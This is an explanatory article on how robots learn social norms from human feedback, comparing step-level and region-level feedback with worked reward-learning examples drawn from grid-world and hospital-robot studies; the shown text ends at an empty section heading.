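# How specific should human feedback be when robots learn norms?

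## What are norms, reward learning and feedback granularity?

Robots that work among people have to follow norms, social rules that nobody has written down for them in full. One way to teach a robot these rules is for a person to watch it act, or look over its plan, and respond. The robot then adjusts its reward function, an internal scoring of behaviour, until the scores fit the person's responses. This is called reward learning from human feedback. The granularity of feedback is how much behaviour one piece of it covers, which can range from a single small act (fine) to a large stretch of behaviour (coarse).

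For example, a hospital robot might have to carry medication from the pharmacy to a nurses' station, where the shortest route runs through an isolation room that staff want it to avoid. The teacher can mark the room as unacceptable on the floor plan, or she can wait until the robot turns left towards the door and correct that single step by telling it to go straight on. If the room takes up six squares of floor and the robot can move in four directions from each, marking the room covers 24 combinations of square and direction, while the correction covers one.

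Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) built a simple version of this task in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. Their robot moves through a five-by-ten grid and must reach a square of the goal colour while avoiding squares of prohibited colours, which stand for rooms. Programs called teacher models give the feedback in place of human teachers.

### Norms

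The rule about the isolation room is a norm. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community demand it of one another and enough of them follow it. They write this as N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩, where S is the community (here the ward staff), C is the context, A is the action, D is whether the action is prescribed or prohibited, f is how strongly, and P is how widely people comply. On one version of the scale, f runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Entering the isolation room would be close to −1, while pausing briefly in a busy corridor might be only slightly below 0.

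The demand condition separates norms from habits and tastes. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, illustrate this with coffee. Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do the same, whereas people do demand that others queue for it. A robot with one teacher can't tell from a single "no" whether she is expressing a rule of the ward or only her own preference for a clear corridor.

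Norms also depend on context, which includes location, time of day, what is going on, and who is present and in what role. Malle and colleagues imagine a nurse-assistant robot that first learns to be quiet in a patient's room, then to answer when the patient asks a question, and then to announce itself when it delivers medication. These rules look contradictory until the robot can distinguish between different situations in that room. A blanket judgement on a room may therefore need exceptions later. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper robot guesses what kind of scene it is in, gets the right answer from a person, and then asks whether particular actions are permissible there.

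Some norms are prohibitions, like the one against entering the isolation room, and others are prescriptions. A prohibition rules out an action but leaves open what to do instead, while a prescription names the thing to do. Malle and colleagues think a robot most needs to know the prescriptions of a context, because a single prescription is enough for it to start acting, whereas the list of prohibitions is endless. Prohibitions are harder to learn without a teacher, however, because there is nothing to observe when everyone obeys them. If no member of staff enters the isolation room, an observer can't tell whether the room is off limits or just of no interest. Disapproval would reveal the norm, but only after somebody had broken it, and a hospital is a poor place for a robot to learn by breaking rules. Malle and colleagues instead propose a game in which the robot presents a plan in text or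 virtual reality and people from the community correct it before anything happens.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is the situation the robot is in at one moment; for the delivery robot, mostly its position. An *action* is something it can do there, such as moving one square north. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often in the form of probabilities. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, in which the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

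r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ on the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function by hand, whereas in reward learning the robot estimates it from what people tell it. Estimating a separate number for every square of floor would be wasteful, so Hsiung and colleagues' robot describes each square by a *feature*, its colour, and learns one weight per colour. It therefore learns only five numbers for a grid of fifty squares. In the hospital, the corresponding feature would be the type of room.

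In an invented example, reaching the nurses' station is worth 10, corridor squares are worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The route through the isolation room takes six steps, the third and fourth of which are inside the room. The detour takes ten. With no weight on isolation rooms, the short route scores 10 × 0.9⁵, about 5.9, and the detour scores 10 × 0.9⁹, about 3.9, so the robot cuts through the room. With a weight of −5, the two isolation-room squares lower the short route's score by 7.7 after discounting, to −1.8, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of −1, the short route still scores 4.4, and the robot still cuts through even though it has, in a sense, learned that isolation rooms are bad. Its behaviour changes only when the weight is more negative than about −1.3.

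*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues, 2022) treats a set of context-specific norms as a reward function. This is convenient but contested. Other rewards can outweigh a norm in a reward function, so a robot in enough of a hurry will break it. Malle and colleagues object that a plain reward maximiser values an action only for the state it leads to, while norms attach value to the action itself. For example, a patient ends up informed whether the robot tells her something politely or bluntly. They add that the usual reward function doesn't distinguish a community's norm from one person's preference. They would also penalise the robot for violations but not reward it for mere compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it happens not to be breaking.

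Other designs use norms to filter actions instead of weighing them against the task. In the STAR framework, from *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018), the robot learns two functions from its teacher. One scores how effective an action is, and the other classifies it as socially acceptable or not. The robot then takes the most effective action that is classified as acceptable. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* also uses constraints, which specify the actions that are obligatory or permitted in a state. Such a filter keeps the robot out of the isolation room however late the delivery is. Whether that is an advantage depends on the norm. Malle and colleagues want a robot that can break a moderate prohibition to satisfy a strong prescription, which requires some way to compare the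 two, such as giving both weights.

### Instruction, evaluation, demonstration and comparison

An *instruction*, such as "straight on", tells the robot which action to take. An *evaluation* rates what the robot did or proposes to do, with a number or a word like "bad". In a *demonstration* the teacher carries out the task herself, for instance by steering the robot from the pharmacy to the nurses' station with a joystick. In a *preference comparison* she watches two runs and picks the better one.

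The literature does not make these distinctions consistently. Najar and Chetouani (2020) criticize this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, and they separate demonstration from advice by whether the teacher has to perform the task, which only demonstration requires. They also classify advice by its timing, so guidance concerns the robot's next action and feedback concerns its last one. A correction, such as "not left, straight on", comes after an action, implies that it was wrong and supplies the right one, so it both evaluates and instructs.

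Marking the isolation room as unacceptable fits less neatly. It can be seen as an evaluation of a region of the building. But *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) has a separate category, description, for rules and constraints that a person sets about how things should be, and a keep-out rule would belong there. The mark can be classed as either, depending on whether we think the teacher is judging the room or stating a rule about it.

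### Four meanings of "granularity"

The framework of Metz and colleagues is the fullest attempt to classify human feedback. It draws on 141 papers and has nine dimensions, including the teacher's intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe, or no intent) and whether the feedback is about something the robot did or something hypothetical. Formally, a piece of feedback, once processed, assigns a value to a target. The target is a set of behaviours, which can range from one action in one state to every course of behaviour the robot could follow. The value might be good or bad, a number, or a relation such as "better than".

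In work on teaching robots, "granularity" can refer to at least four things. The word occurs twice among the nine dimensions, with a different meaning each time, and neither meaning is the contrast between a room and a step.

**Level of abstraction.** Region-level feedback is a judgement on a whole set of states, such as the isolation room. Action-level feedback is a judgement or instruction about one action in one state, such as the step the robot has just taken. Metz and colleagues call the closest dimension "content level". Their instance-level feedback concerns particular states and actions, and their feature-level feedback concerns a property that many of them share. They also have a third level for remarks about the teaching itself, such as a teacher's warning that her eyesight is poor. Their levels match the region and action levels only roughly, because a teacher could also mark out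 a region by listing its squares one by one.

Kaufmann and colleagues caution that the level of abstraction is the level at which the person sees and judges the behaviour, which may differ from the features inside the reward model. The two can easily differ in the hospital. The teacher corrects a single step at the door of one isolation room. If the learning algorithm accounts for her correction by lowering the weight on isolation rooms, the robot will avoid every isolation room in the building. Her feedback covered one action in one state, but it affected many more because of how the robot represents rooms.

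Feedback can cover different spans of time, from a single moment ("Wrong", said as the robot crosses the threshold) to a whole run ("That delivery went badly"). Metz and colleagues call this temporal granularity and treat it as a spectrum from a single state through a segment and an episode (one complete run of the task) to the robot's entire behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues use "granularity" alone to mean the same thing, and the word also had this meaning in *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an earlier software interface for collecting mixed kinds of feedback. Researchers who study how people teach can measure temporal granularity by the window of time that a response covers.

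In ten seconds of driving, the robot may pass through a corridor, an isolation room and a lift lobby, so a judgement on those ten seconds covers three types of room together. The mark on the floor plan applies whenever the robot is in the marked room.

**Generality of the rule.** "Do not go in there now" applies to one occasion, while "Never enter a room with a red sign on the door" applies even to rooms the robot has not yet seen. Najar and Chetouani call these contextual and general advice. General advice contains everything the robot needs to apply it, so the teacher can give it before the robot has moved. With contextual advice, the robot has to work out from the situation what "there" and "now" refer to.

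Generality is different from abstraction, though the two are easy to confuse. "Keep out of room 12" is about a room but is quite particular, while "Always stop before you reverse through a doorway" is about one kind of step but applies to every doorway in the hospital. Metz and colleagues don't treat generality as a separate dimension. They include general rules under descriptive intent, hypothetical targets and the coarsest level of temporal granularity. One of their examples at that level is that the household robot should not fold shirts because shirts go straight on hangers. This is a standing rule about one type of garment, so classifying it as feedback on the robot's entire behaviour confuses a rule that isn't tied to a particular time with a judgement on everything the robot does.

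**Richness** is how many different answers a piece of feedback could have been. A thumbs-down is one of two possible answers, and a rating from −2 to 2 is one of five. When a teacher pushes the robot's arm aside by hand, the force and direction come from a continuum. Metz and colleagues call this dimension "choice set size", with the steps binary, discrete and infinite, but they define it as "value granularity", which is where the confusion over the word "granularity" starts. The other three meanings of the word concern what the feedback is about. In what follows, "granularity" never means richness.

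| What varies | Metz and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level of abstraction | content level: instance, feature, meta-level | abstraction: instance, feature |
| Span of time | temporal granularity: state, segment, episode, entire behaviour | granularity: step, segment, episode |
| Generality of the rule | no separate dimension | no separate dimension |
| Richness | choice set size, or "value granularity": binary, discrete, infinite | no separate dimension |

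*A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) uses the word in yet another way, for the difference between instructions, which give information about the policy, and descriptions, which give information about the reward function. Metz and colleagues would call that a difference of intent.

The difference between richness and coverage is clearest over a whole run. Suppose the teacher watches a delivery of ten steps and says "bad". Her feedback is coarse, since it covers all ten steps, and poor, since the only other thing she could have said was "good". If she instead writes out a complete route plan, step by step, her feedback is just as coarse but much richer. With four possible moves at each step, she chose from 4¹⁰ plans, a little over a million, counting those that run into walls. Fine feedback can also be poor, such as "bad" said of one step, or rich, such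 as a nudge of the joystick at one moment, with its exact angle and force.

A plan differs from a rating in where the information lies. When a teacher rates a run, the run is given and the information is in her rating. When she writes a plan or gives a demonstration, the value is more or less fixed, because what she shows is presumably good, so the information is in which of the possible behaviours she chose. Counting the answers she could have given works in both cases.

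The behavior a teacher rates can also differ from the behavior she is reacting to. Metz and colleagues describe partial coverage, in which a person rates an entire episode but is reacting to one salient part of it. The teacher who calls the whole delivery "bad" may have objected only to the two squares inside the isolation room. Her feedback then covers ten steps, though she had nothing against eight of them, and the robot can't directly tell which eight.

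## How does a robot turn a teacher's feedback into a reward function?

The robot in Hsiung and colleagues' simulation starts by guessing how much each colour of square is worth. It plans as though the guess were correct, takes a step, and receives either an instruction or a rating from its teacher. It then changes the guess so that its plan fits the feedback better, and plans again. The teacher never has to say how many points to deduct for an isolation room, which few people could decide sensibly.

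### From weights to behaviour

Hsiung and colleagues write the reward as R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) lists the features of state s (here only its colour) and w lists the weights.

To plan, the robot calculates a *Q-value* for each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. When every move leads to a known square s′,

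Q(s, a) = R(s′) + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The robot starts with arbitrary Q-values, applies this equation to every square, and repeats until the numbers settle.

Most planners set V(s′) to the largest Q-value available in s′, assuming the robot will pick the best action there. Hsiung and colleagues instead use the *softmax Bellman operator*, which averages the Q-values in s′, giving higher ones more weight. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) defines an action's weight as exp(τQ) divided by the sum of exp(τQ) over all actions in that state. If two actions are worth 4 and 2 and τ is 1, the better one gets 88% of the weight and the average is about 3.8, where most planners would use 4. As τ grows, the average approaches the maximum.

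Using the maximum guarantees that each pass through the equation brings the Q-values closer to a single answer, but the softmax average loses this guarantee for some values of τ. Song and colleagues prove that the Q-values still end up within a bounded distance of the optimal ones, even if they don't settle on a single answer.

The robot's policy is also a softmax. The probability π(a|s; w) of taking action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. These probabilities depend on the weights w, so feedback about an action is indirect evidence about the weights.

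### From feedback to weights

The robot stores every instruction, as the action a_f that the teacher named in state s, and looks for the weights that make these actions most probable under its own policy. That is, it maximises the likelihood

∏ π(a_f | s; w)

where the product runs over the stored instructions. If the teacher has said "straight on" at the door of the isolation room, weights that make the robot likely to go straight on there score better than weights that make it likely to turn in.

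For a rating f of an action a, the robot instead reduces the loss

−f log π(a | s; w)

The feedback f can be any real number. A positive f pushes the action's probability up and a negative f pushes it down, with a force proportional to the size of f. Hsiung and colleagues call this a pseudo-loss, and it is used to move w in a suitable direction.

Suppose the robot has to choose once between entering the room and taking a detour. Entering is worth w and the detour is worth 0. When w = 0, the robot enters half the time. The learning rate, which scales each change to w, is 0.5.

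- The teacher rates entering at −2. The log-probability of entering rises with w at a rate of 0.5 (one minus the current chance of entering), so w changes by 0.5 × (−2) × 0.5 = −0.5. The chance of entering falls from 50% to about 38%.
- The teacher says "detour". The log-probability of the detour falls as w rises, also at a rate of 0.5, so w changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The chance of entering falls to about 44%.

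The rating has more effect here only because the teacher chose −2. A rating of −1 would have had exactly the same effect as the instruction. As learning goes on, an instruction has less effect because the robot is already likely to follow it, while a negative rating has more effect as the robot takes the rated action less often. Once the robot enters only 10% of the time, another "detour" moves w by 0.05, whereas another −2 moves it by 0.9. The loss for a negative rating also has no lower limit, so a few careless ratings of a rare action could change a weight a lot.

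With more than two actions, a bad rating has the further drawback that, like a prohibition, it leaves open what to do instead.

### Learning through the planner

In the one-step choice, the value of entering was w. On a longer route, the value of a step depends on every square after it, so the robot has to work out how a small change in each weight would alter each Q-value. This is called differentiating through the planner.

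An ordinary planner makes this awkward. Where two routes are equally good, a tiny change in a weight switches the robot from one to the other, and the maximum has no single slope at that point. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round the problem with smooth approximations to the maximum. One of these, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, leads to a rule that looks much like the planning equation:

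∂Q(s, a)/∂w = ∂R(s′)/∂w + γ Σ p(b) ∂Q(s′, b)/∂w

The sum runs over the actions b available in s′, and p(b) is the softmax weight of each. If w is the weight of one colour, ∂R(s′)/∂w is 1 when s′ has that colour and 0 otherwise. The expression is then a count of the squares of that colour on the path ahead, with later squares discounted. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives the same result for rewards in general. The softmax average that Hsiung and colleagues use has a slightly more complicated derivative, which their software computes automatically, but the count is a good approximation.

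After a good rating, the robot makes the action more probable by raising the weights of features that are more common on the path after that action than on the average path, and lowering the weights of features that are less common there. After a bad rating, it does the reverse.

For example, suppose the delivery robot is at the door of the isolation room and can take two routes to the nurses' station. All its weights are zero, and γ is 0.9. If it enters the room, it crosses two isolation-room squares and one corridor square on the way, and if it takes the detour, it crosses seven corridor squares. The teacher rates entering at −2. The learning rate is 0.05 this time because the counts are larger than in the one-step choice.

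| Feature | Discounted count through the room | Discounted count on the detour | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation room | 1.90 | 0 | −0.095 |
| Corridor | 0.81 | 5.22 | +0.220 |
| Nurses' station | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.013 |

The chance of entering falls from 50% to about 24%, as the teacher wanted. But the corridor weight changes most, because the detour contains so many corridor steps, and the station weight falls slightly, because the forbidden route reaches the station sooner. A robot that had learned only from this feedback would have a reason to stay in corridors but none to deliver anything. Later feedback, such as instructions that lead to the station, would have to correct this. A comment on one step is evidence about every difference between the paths that include the step and those that avoid it, though the teacher may have had only one of those differences in mind.

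### TAMER and COACH

The pseudo-loss also depends on what a rating is assumed to measure, which researchers had disagreed about for more than a decade. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) treated ratings as something to predict. Their method, TAMER, fits a function H(s, a) to the trainer's ratings so far and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

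TAMER doesn't look ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when she rates it. They argue that this removes most of the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later result. Her reaction time is still a problem when actions follow one another too quickly for her to rate each one. TAMER then spreads each rating over the recent actions, leaving out the last 0.2 seconds because nobody reacts faster than that. It learns nothing from silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

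Nine people trained TAMER programs in Tetris by rating their play. By the third game, these programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while programs that learned without a trainer cleared five or fewer. The best of the programs without a trainer eventually did better than the TAMER programs, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so that H would change during training, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested a similar idea by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Each dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two runs it was bad (it walked through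 the green), alright (it avoided the green but took a roundabout route) or good. In the third run every dog's behaviour was alright.

The first step of that third run was identical for everyone, but its average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People rated the step against what they had come to expect from the dog, which makes their feedback *policy-dependent*.

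MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a rating as an *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. Their algorithm, COACH, changes the parameters θ of the policy by α f ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s), where α is the learning rate and ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. Since ∇π/π equals ∇ log π, this is the same push that the pseudo-loss produces. The difference lies in where the push goes. COACH applies it directly to the policy, and Hsiung and colleagues carry it back through the planner to the reward weights, so their robot ends up with a reward function that it can use to plan from other starting points.

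Teachers naturally give less praise once a robot behaves well, and the two views of a rating lead to different results when this happens. An action that the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, so fading praise is consistent with COACH. TAMER instead lowers its estimate of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated TAMER's problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained it to stay put near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed put. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward because the single reward had lowered its prediction for staying.

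COACH learned all five of the behaviours tested on the TurtleBot, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching strategies that COACH was built to exploit, so the comparison is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often ordinary teachers would run into it.

Researchers have since interpreted ratings in other ways. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the simulated ratings measure the total discounted reward over up to 50 steps, sorted into ten bins. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) assumes that people's standards drift, and converts ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts TAMER and COACH in separate categories because TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted ratings, while COACH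 uses ratings only to steer the policy.

### The simulation

Hsiung and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would cope with teachers of different kinds, so they wrote six teacher models. One always names the best action. Three others give ratings that take no account of the robot's current policy:

- the advantage of the action, calculated from the teacher's own optimal policy;
- the same advantage, mapped onto whole numbers from −2 to 2;
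- a *path-cost* rating, which ranks the action on the assumption that the robot will behave perfectly afterwards, and adds a penalty if the action itself breaks a norm.

Hsiung and colleagues call these three teachers myopic, or short-sighted. The other two are policy-dependent and forward-looking. They calculate an action's advantage from the robot's current policy, with a high discount factor so that distant consequences matter. One of them then maps the result to a whole number from −2 to 2.

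Training lasted 100 episodes of at most 100 steps on the five-by-ten grid. The researchers repeated it with 50 random seeds and varied the robot's own discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. To measure norm violations, they started the robot on each of the 50 squares and had it take its most probable action at each step until it revisited a square or had visited them all. They then averaged the number of violations over the starting squares. Goal success was the share of starting squares from which the robot reached the goal within 50 steps. Both measures describe what the robot has learned and leave out the norms it broke while learning, which a hospital would also care about.

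Robots that learned from the whole-number version of the forward-looking, policy-dependent ratings behaved inconsistently. Those with a high discount factor reached the goal but broke many norms on the way, and those with a low one broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal.

An invented example shows how such ratings can mislead. Suppose the teacher values the nurses' station at 10 and each isolation-room square at −3, with γ at 0.9. From the door, the route through the room is worth about 1.6 and the detour about 4.8, so the robot should take the detour. Before it learns the detour, though, the robot usually wanders up and down the corridor, which is worth 0. Cutting through the room is better than wandering, with an advantage of about +1.6, so the teacher approves. Once the robot has learned the detour, entering the room has an advantage of about −3.2, so she disapproves. She applies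 the same standard both times, but the robot takes her first rating as approval of stepping into an isolation room.

Hsiung and colleagues explain their result by a mismatch of this sort. The teacher rates the long-term consequences of a step under the current policy, but the robot treats the rating as a judgement of that step alone. The teacher also doesn't know the robot's discount factor and assumes that the robot gives weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal ten steps away keeps 39% of its value. With 0.1, it keeps a billionth, so even a tiny difference between the weights of two ordinary colours outweighs it. This helps to explain why the short-sighted robots avoided trouble but made no progress towards the goal.

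The path-cost ratings worked much better. Violations stayed low whatever the robot's discount factor, and forward-looking robots also learned to reach the goal. A path-cost rating concerns only the latest action and penalises a violation when it happens, which matches how the robot interprets ratings. In the example, entering the room would get a bad rating no matter how aimless the robot's other behaviour was.

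The teachers who worked best differed from the people in the virtual-dog experiment, whose ratings did depend on the learner's policy. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because both of the simulation's policy-dependent teachers were forward-looking and all of its policy-independent raters were myopic. The poor results could therefore come from looking ahead, from depending on the learner's current behaviour, or from both. Testing a myopic teacher who graded on improvement would have helped to separate these explanations.

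Hsiung and colleagues also mixed instructions with path-cost ratings, choosing between the two at random on each step. All the mixtures did well. More instructions tended to reduce violations, and more ratings tended to help the robot reach the goal from more of the starting squares. They judged 70% instructions and 30% ratings to be the best compromise because it kept most of both benefits.

That ratio shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because Hsiung and colleagues describe the effect of the proportions as modest and report no statistical test between neighbouring mixtures. They also don't explain why instructions did more to prevent violations, which is a little surprising given that the ratings included an explicit penalty for them. The evidence is stronger that one algorithm could learn from both kinds of feedback in any proportion, even when they arrived in random order. Human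 teachers would presumably time their feedback better, but unlike a program that already knows the best action in every square, they would also make mistakes.

### A judgement on a whole room

All of this feedback concerned single steps. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* later let teachers say which rooms were acceptable. The mathematics allows this because a likelihood only needs a formula for how probable the teacher's judgement would be under given weights. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, combines separate likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops in one reward model, and can include any other type of feedback that has its own likelihood.

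A mark on the isolation room could enter through the policy, as an instruction to stay out that applies at every door at once. The likelihood then gains the factor

∏ (1 − π(enter | s; w))

where the product runs over the squares s outside the doors. If the room has one door and the robot faces the one-step choice from before, this has the same effect as "detour" and moves w from 0 to −0.25. With three such doors it moves w to −0.75, and the chance of entering at each door drops from 50% to about 32%, before the robot has visited any of them. It is debatable whether the mark should count three times. The teacher made one decision, and the formula treats it as three independent pieces of evidence.

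The mark could also bypass the planner and act on the reward directly. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a general model in which the probability of a human choice c is proportional to exp(β r(c)). Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option; with a perfectly reliable person, every choice becomes a constraint on the weights. Suppose "acceptable" stands for a step into the room, worth w, and "unacceptable" stands for staying out, worth 0. Then

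P(unacceptable | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(βw))

With β = 1 and the same learning rate of 0.5, the mark again moves w from 0 to −0.25. It leaves the weights of corridors and the nurses' station unchanged, whereas the −2 at the door changed all three weights. The teacher has told the robot which feature she objects to, so it no longer has to infer this from the difference between two routes.

The direct version, however, ignores what the robot will do. In the earlier example with the station worth 10, the robot kept cutting through the room until the weight w fell below about −1.3. The direct formula lowers w by less and less as w falls, whether or not the robot has changed its route. The version that works through the policy keeps lowering w by large amounts as long as the robot is likely to go in.

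## Does feedback on whole regions speed learning and reduce norm violations?

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* makes the most direct comparison of the two levels. Programs acting as teachers gave feedback to a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a grid world without breaking norms. Their lower-level feedback covered how to move through a particular room, and their higher-level feedback covered which rooms were acceptable to move through. According to the abstract, the higher-level feedback improved the robot's learning speed and performance.

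The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. "Performance" could mean that the robot reached the goal more often, broke fewer norms, or both, so the result is better evidence about speed than about violations. The result also doesn't show whether human teachers would produce the same gain.

Region-level feedback also concerns norms more directly, since it is about which rooms are acceptable, while step-level feedback is largely about finding a route across a room, which a robot with a map can do for itself. Part of the gain from region-level feedback may have come from sparing the robot advice it didn't need. If so, the gain would be smaller when compared with a step-level teacher who commented only when a norm was at stake.

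### Six rooms

A hypothetical example shows how feedback on whole regions could help. A hospital floor has six rooms of 25 squares each. One room, which has two doors, is forbidden. The teacher always judges correctly.

If the robot's reward function has a separate value for every square, each judged step gives information about only one square, so the teacher needs up to 150 judgements to cover the floor. Six room labels cover the same floor if the robot has a map that lists the squares in each room. Each label replaces up to 25 judgements, one for each square in the room.

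But few teachers would need to judge every square. If the robot starts outside the forbidden room, one judgement at each of the two doors is enough to keep it out, and it never has to learn about the other 23 squares inside. A single label on the room does the same, so it now saves only one judgement. The label is still more robust, because it applies even if a porter pushes the robot into the room or the hospital opens a third door, when the judgements at the original doors wouldn't help.

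A teacher who responds to whatever the robot happens to do can't pick out the useful squares like this. If each judged step lands on a random square, she will judge many squares several times before the last one comes up. On average she needs

150 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150)

judgements to cover the floor, or about 839. Real robots move from square to square and favour some routes, so this is only a rough guide.

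Now suppose the reward function has one value per room. Feedback on one step in a room then applies to all 25 of its squares, so six well-chosen steps cover the floor. If the steps are random, it takes about 15 on average. If the robot distinguishes rooms by type, and the five acceptable rooms are all of one type, two well-chosen steps are enough.

| Values in the reward function | Feedback | Judgements to cover the floor | Judgements to keep the robot out |
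|---|---|---|---|
| One per square | Single steps | 150 | 2 |
| One per square | Room labels | 6 | 1 |
| One per room | Single steps | 6 | 1 |
| One per room | Room labels | 6 | 1 |

Room labels therefore save the most judgements when the robot's map contains rooms but its reward function doesn't. If the reward function also contains rooms, the robot already applies a judgement on one step to the whole room, as it would a label. If the map doesn't contain rooms either, the robot can't tell which squares a label covers.

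### What the robot already represents

Hsiung and colleagues' robot has one weight per colour of square, so a bad rating on one prohibited square counts against every square of that colour. If the robot in the later room-level study had similar features, its gain can't have come mainly from each judgement covering more squares. It may have come from clearer evidence, since a room label, unlike a rating at a door, can identify the offending feature. Testing both kinds of feedback on two robots, one with room features and one without, would distinguish between these explanations.

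*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) comes closer to testing how the learner's description of states affects learning. Its agents had to learn the norms of institutions, with roles such as buyer and seller. When the only feedback was a judgement at the end of each episode on whether the agent had followed the norms, ordinary learning worked in a simple problem but failed in one with many more states, where an agent that used a simplified, abstract description of the states succeeded. In a third experiment, even the abstract learner failed when it started from scratch, but a policy learned elsewhere worked when transferred to the new setting.

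The study then added feedback during the episode. Ordinary learning now succeeded as well, though it needed more data. The best results came from combining abstract states with the more frequent feedback, in which each judgement covered a shorter span of time. Engineers may therefore be able to get the benefits of abstraction by building it into the robot, while leaving the teacher free to comment on single moments.

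Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, applied abstraction to a physical robot, a motorised wheelchair called Vulcan. A topological map describes a building as a set of places and paths joined by gateways, and leaves out most of the geometry. In University of Michigan buildings, Vulcan recorded how far across a corridor or gateway each pedestrian walked, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right, and counted how often people walked in each part of that range. Because the scale is the same for every corridor, observing a pedestrian in one corridor provides evidence about all of them, whereas on a map of separate squares it would provide evidence only about the squares she walked on.

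The same abstraction keeps encounters with several people manageable. If each of K pedestrians can be in any of N positions across the corridor and walking in either direction, there are (2N)^K possible situations, or 8,000 with ten positions and three pedestrians. Johnson and Kuipers instead divide the corridor into a few lanes, each of which is empty, holds someone walking in the same direction as the robot, or holds someone walking towards it. Two lanes give 3², or nine, situations, and a robot can observe them all in a reasonable time.

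Vulcan used these counts to add a penalty to positions where people seldom walked. Johnson and Kuipers ran the robot around a figure-of-eight circuit for about 90 minutes with this planner and about 90 minutes with their earlier one, which was safe but didn't favour either side. With the new planner, the robot's average side-to-side position in corridors moved from 0.48, almost the middle, to 0.66. It passed oncoming pedestrians on the expected side in 88.5% of 61 encounters, up from 59.5% of 42. The average passing distance hardly changed, from 0.50 metres to 0.52.

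Pedestrians also moved to the right, by about 15 to 20 centimetres in the corridors, but did not shift significantly at gateways. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that a robot that keeps to one side is easier to predict. However, the circuits took place at various times of day, and different crowds might explain some of the difference.

The experiment did not test a planner that learned norms without the topological map, so it shows that Vulcan learned to keep right but not how much the map sped this up. The only support for a speedup is the counting argument, which is a good one. Vulcan also had no teachers and took what most people did as the norm. This works for keeping right, but the robot would also pick up habits that nobody demands. To handle local variation, Johnson and Kuipers sensibly suggest starting with the general pattern and adjusting it as the robot gathers observations in a particular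 building.

A robot can also have the right features but fail to learn how much one of them matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid that should approach a goal and keep its distance from an obstacle. The initial demonstrations leave unclear how much one of these two features matters. This could happen if the demonstrated routes were always well away from the obstacle, since they would look the same whether or not the demonstrator cared about it. The method being tested, ASQ, matched the performance of an idealised benchmark, while the methods it was compared with levelled off at lower performance. The data came from 3,000 layouts with ten paths in each, so a shortage of paths is unlikely to explain the lower results.

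*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tests a robot on a four-by-four grid, where it occasionally slips into a neighbouring square. Some squares are labelled, for example as a pickup point or as a hot or cold area. The learning algorithm receives sequences of positions without these labels and has to work out the structure of tasks such as patrolling four areas in order. A teacher who told such a robot to keep out of the hot area would first have to show it which squares were hot, or wait until it had worked this out.

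### Judging before or after the act

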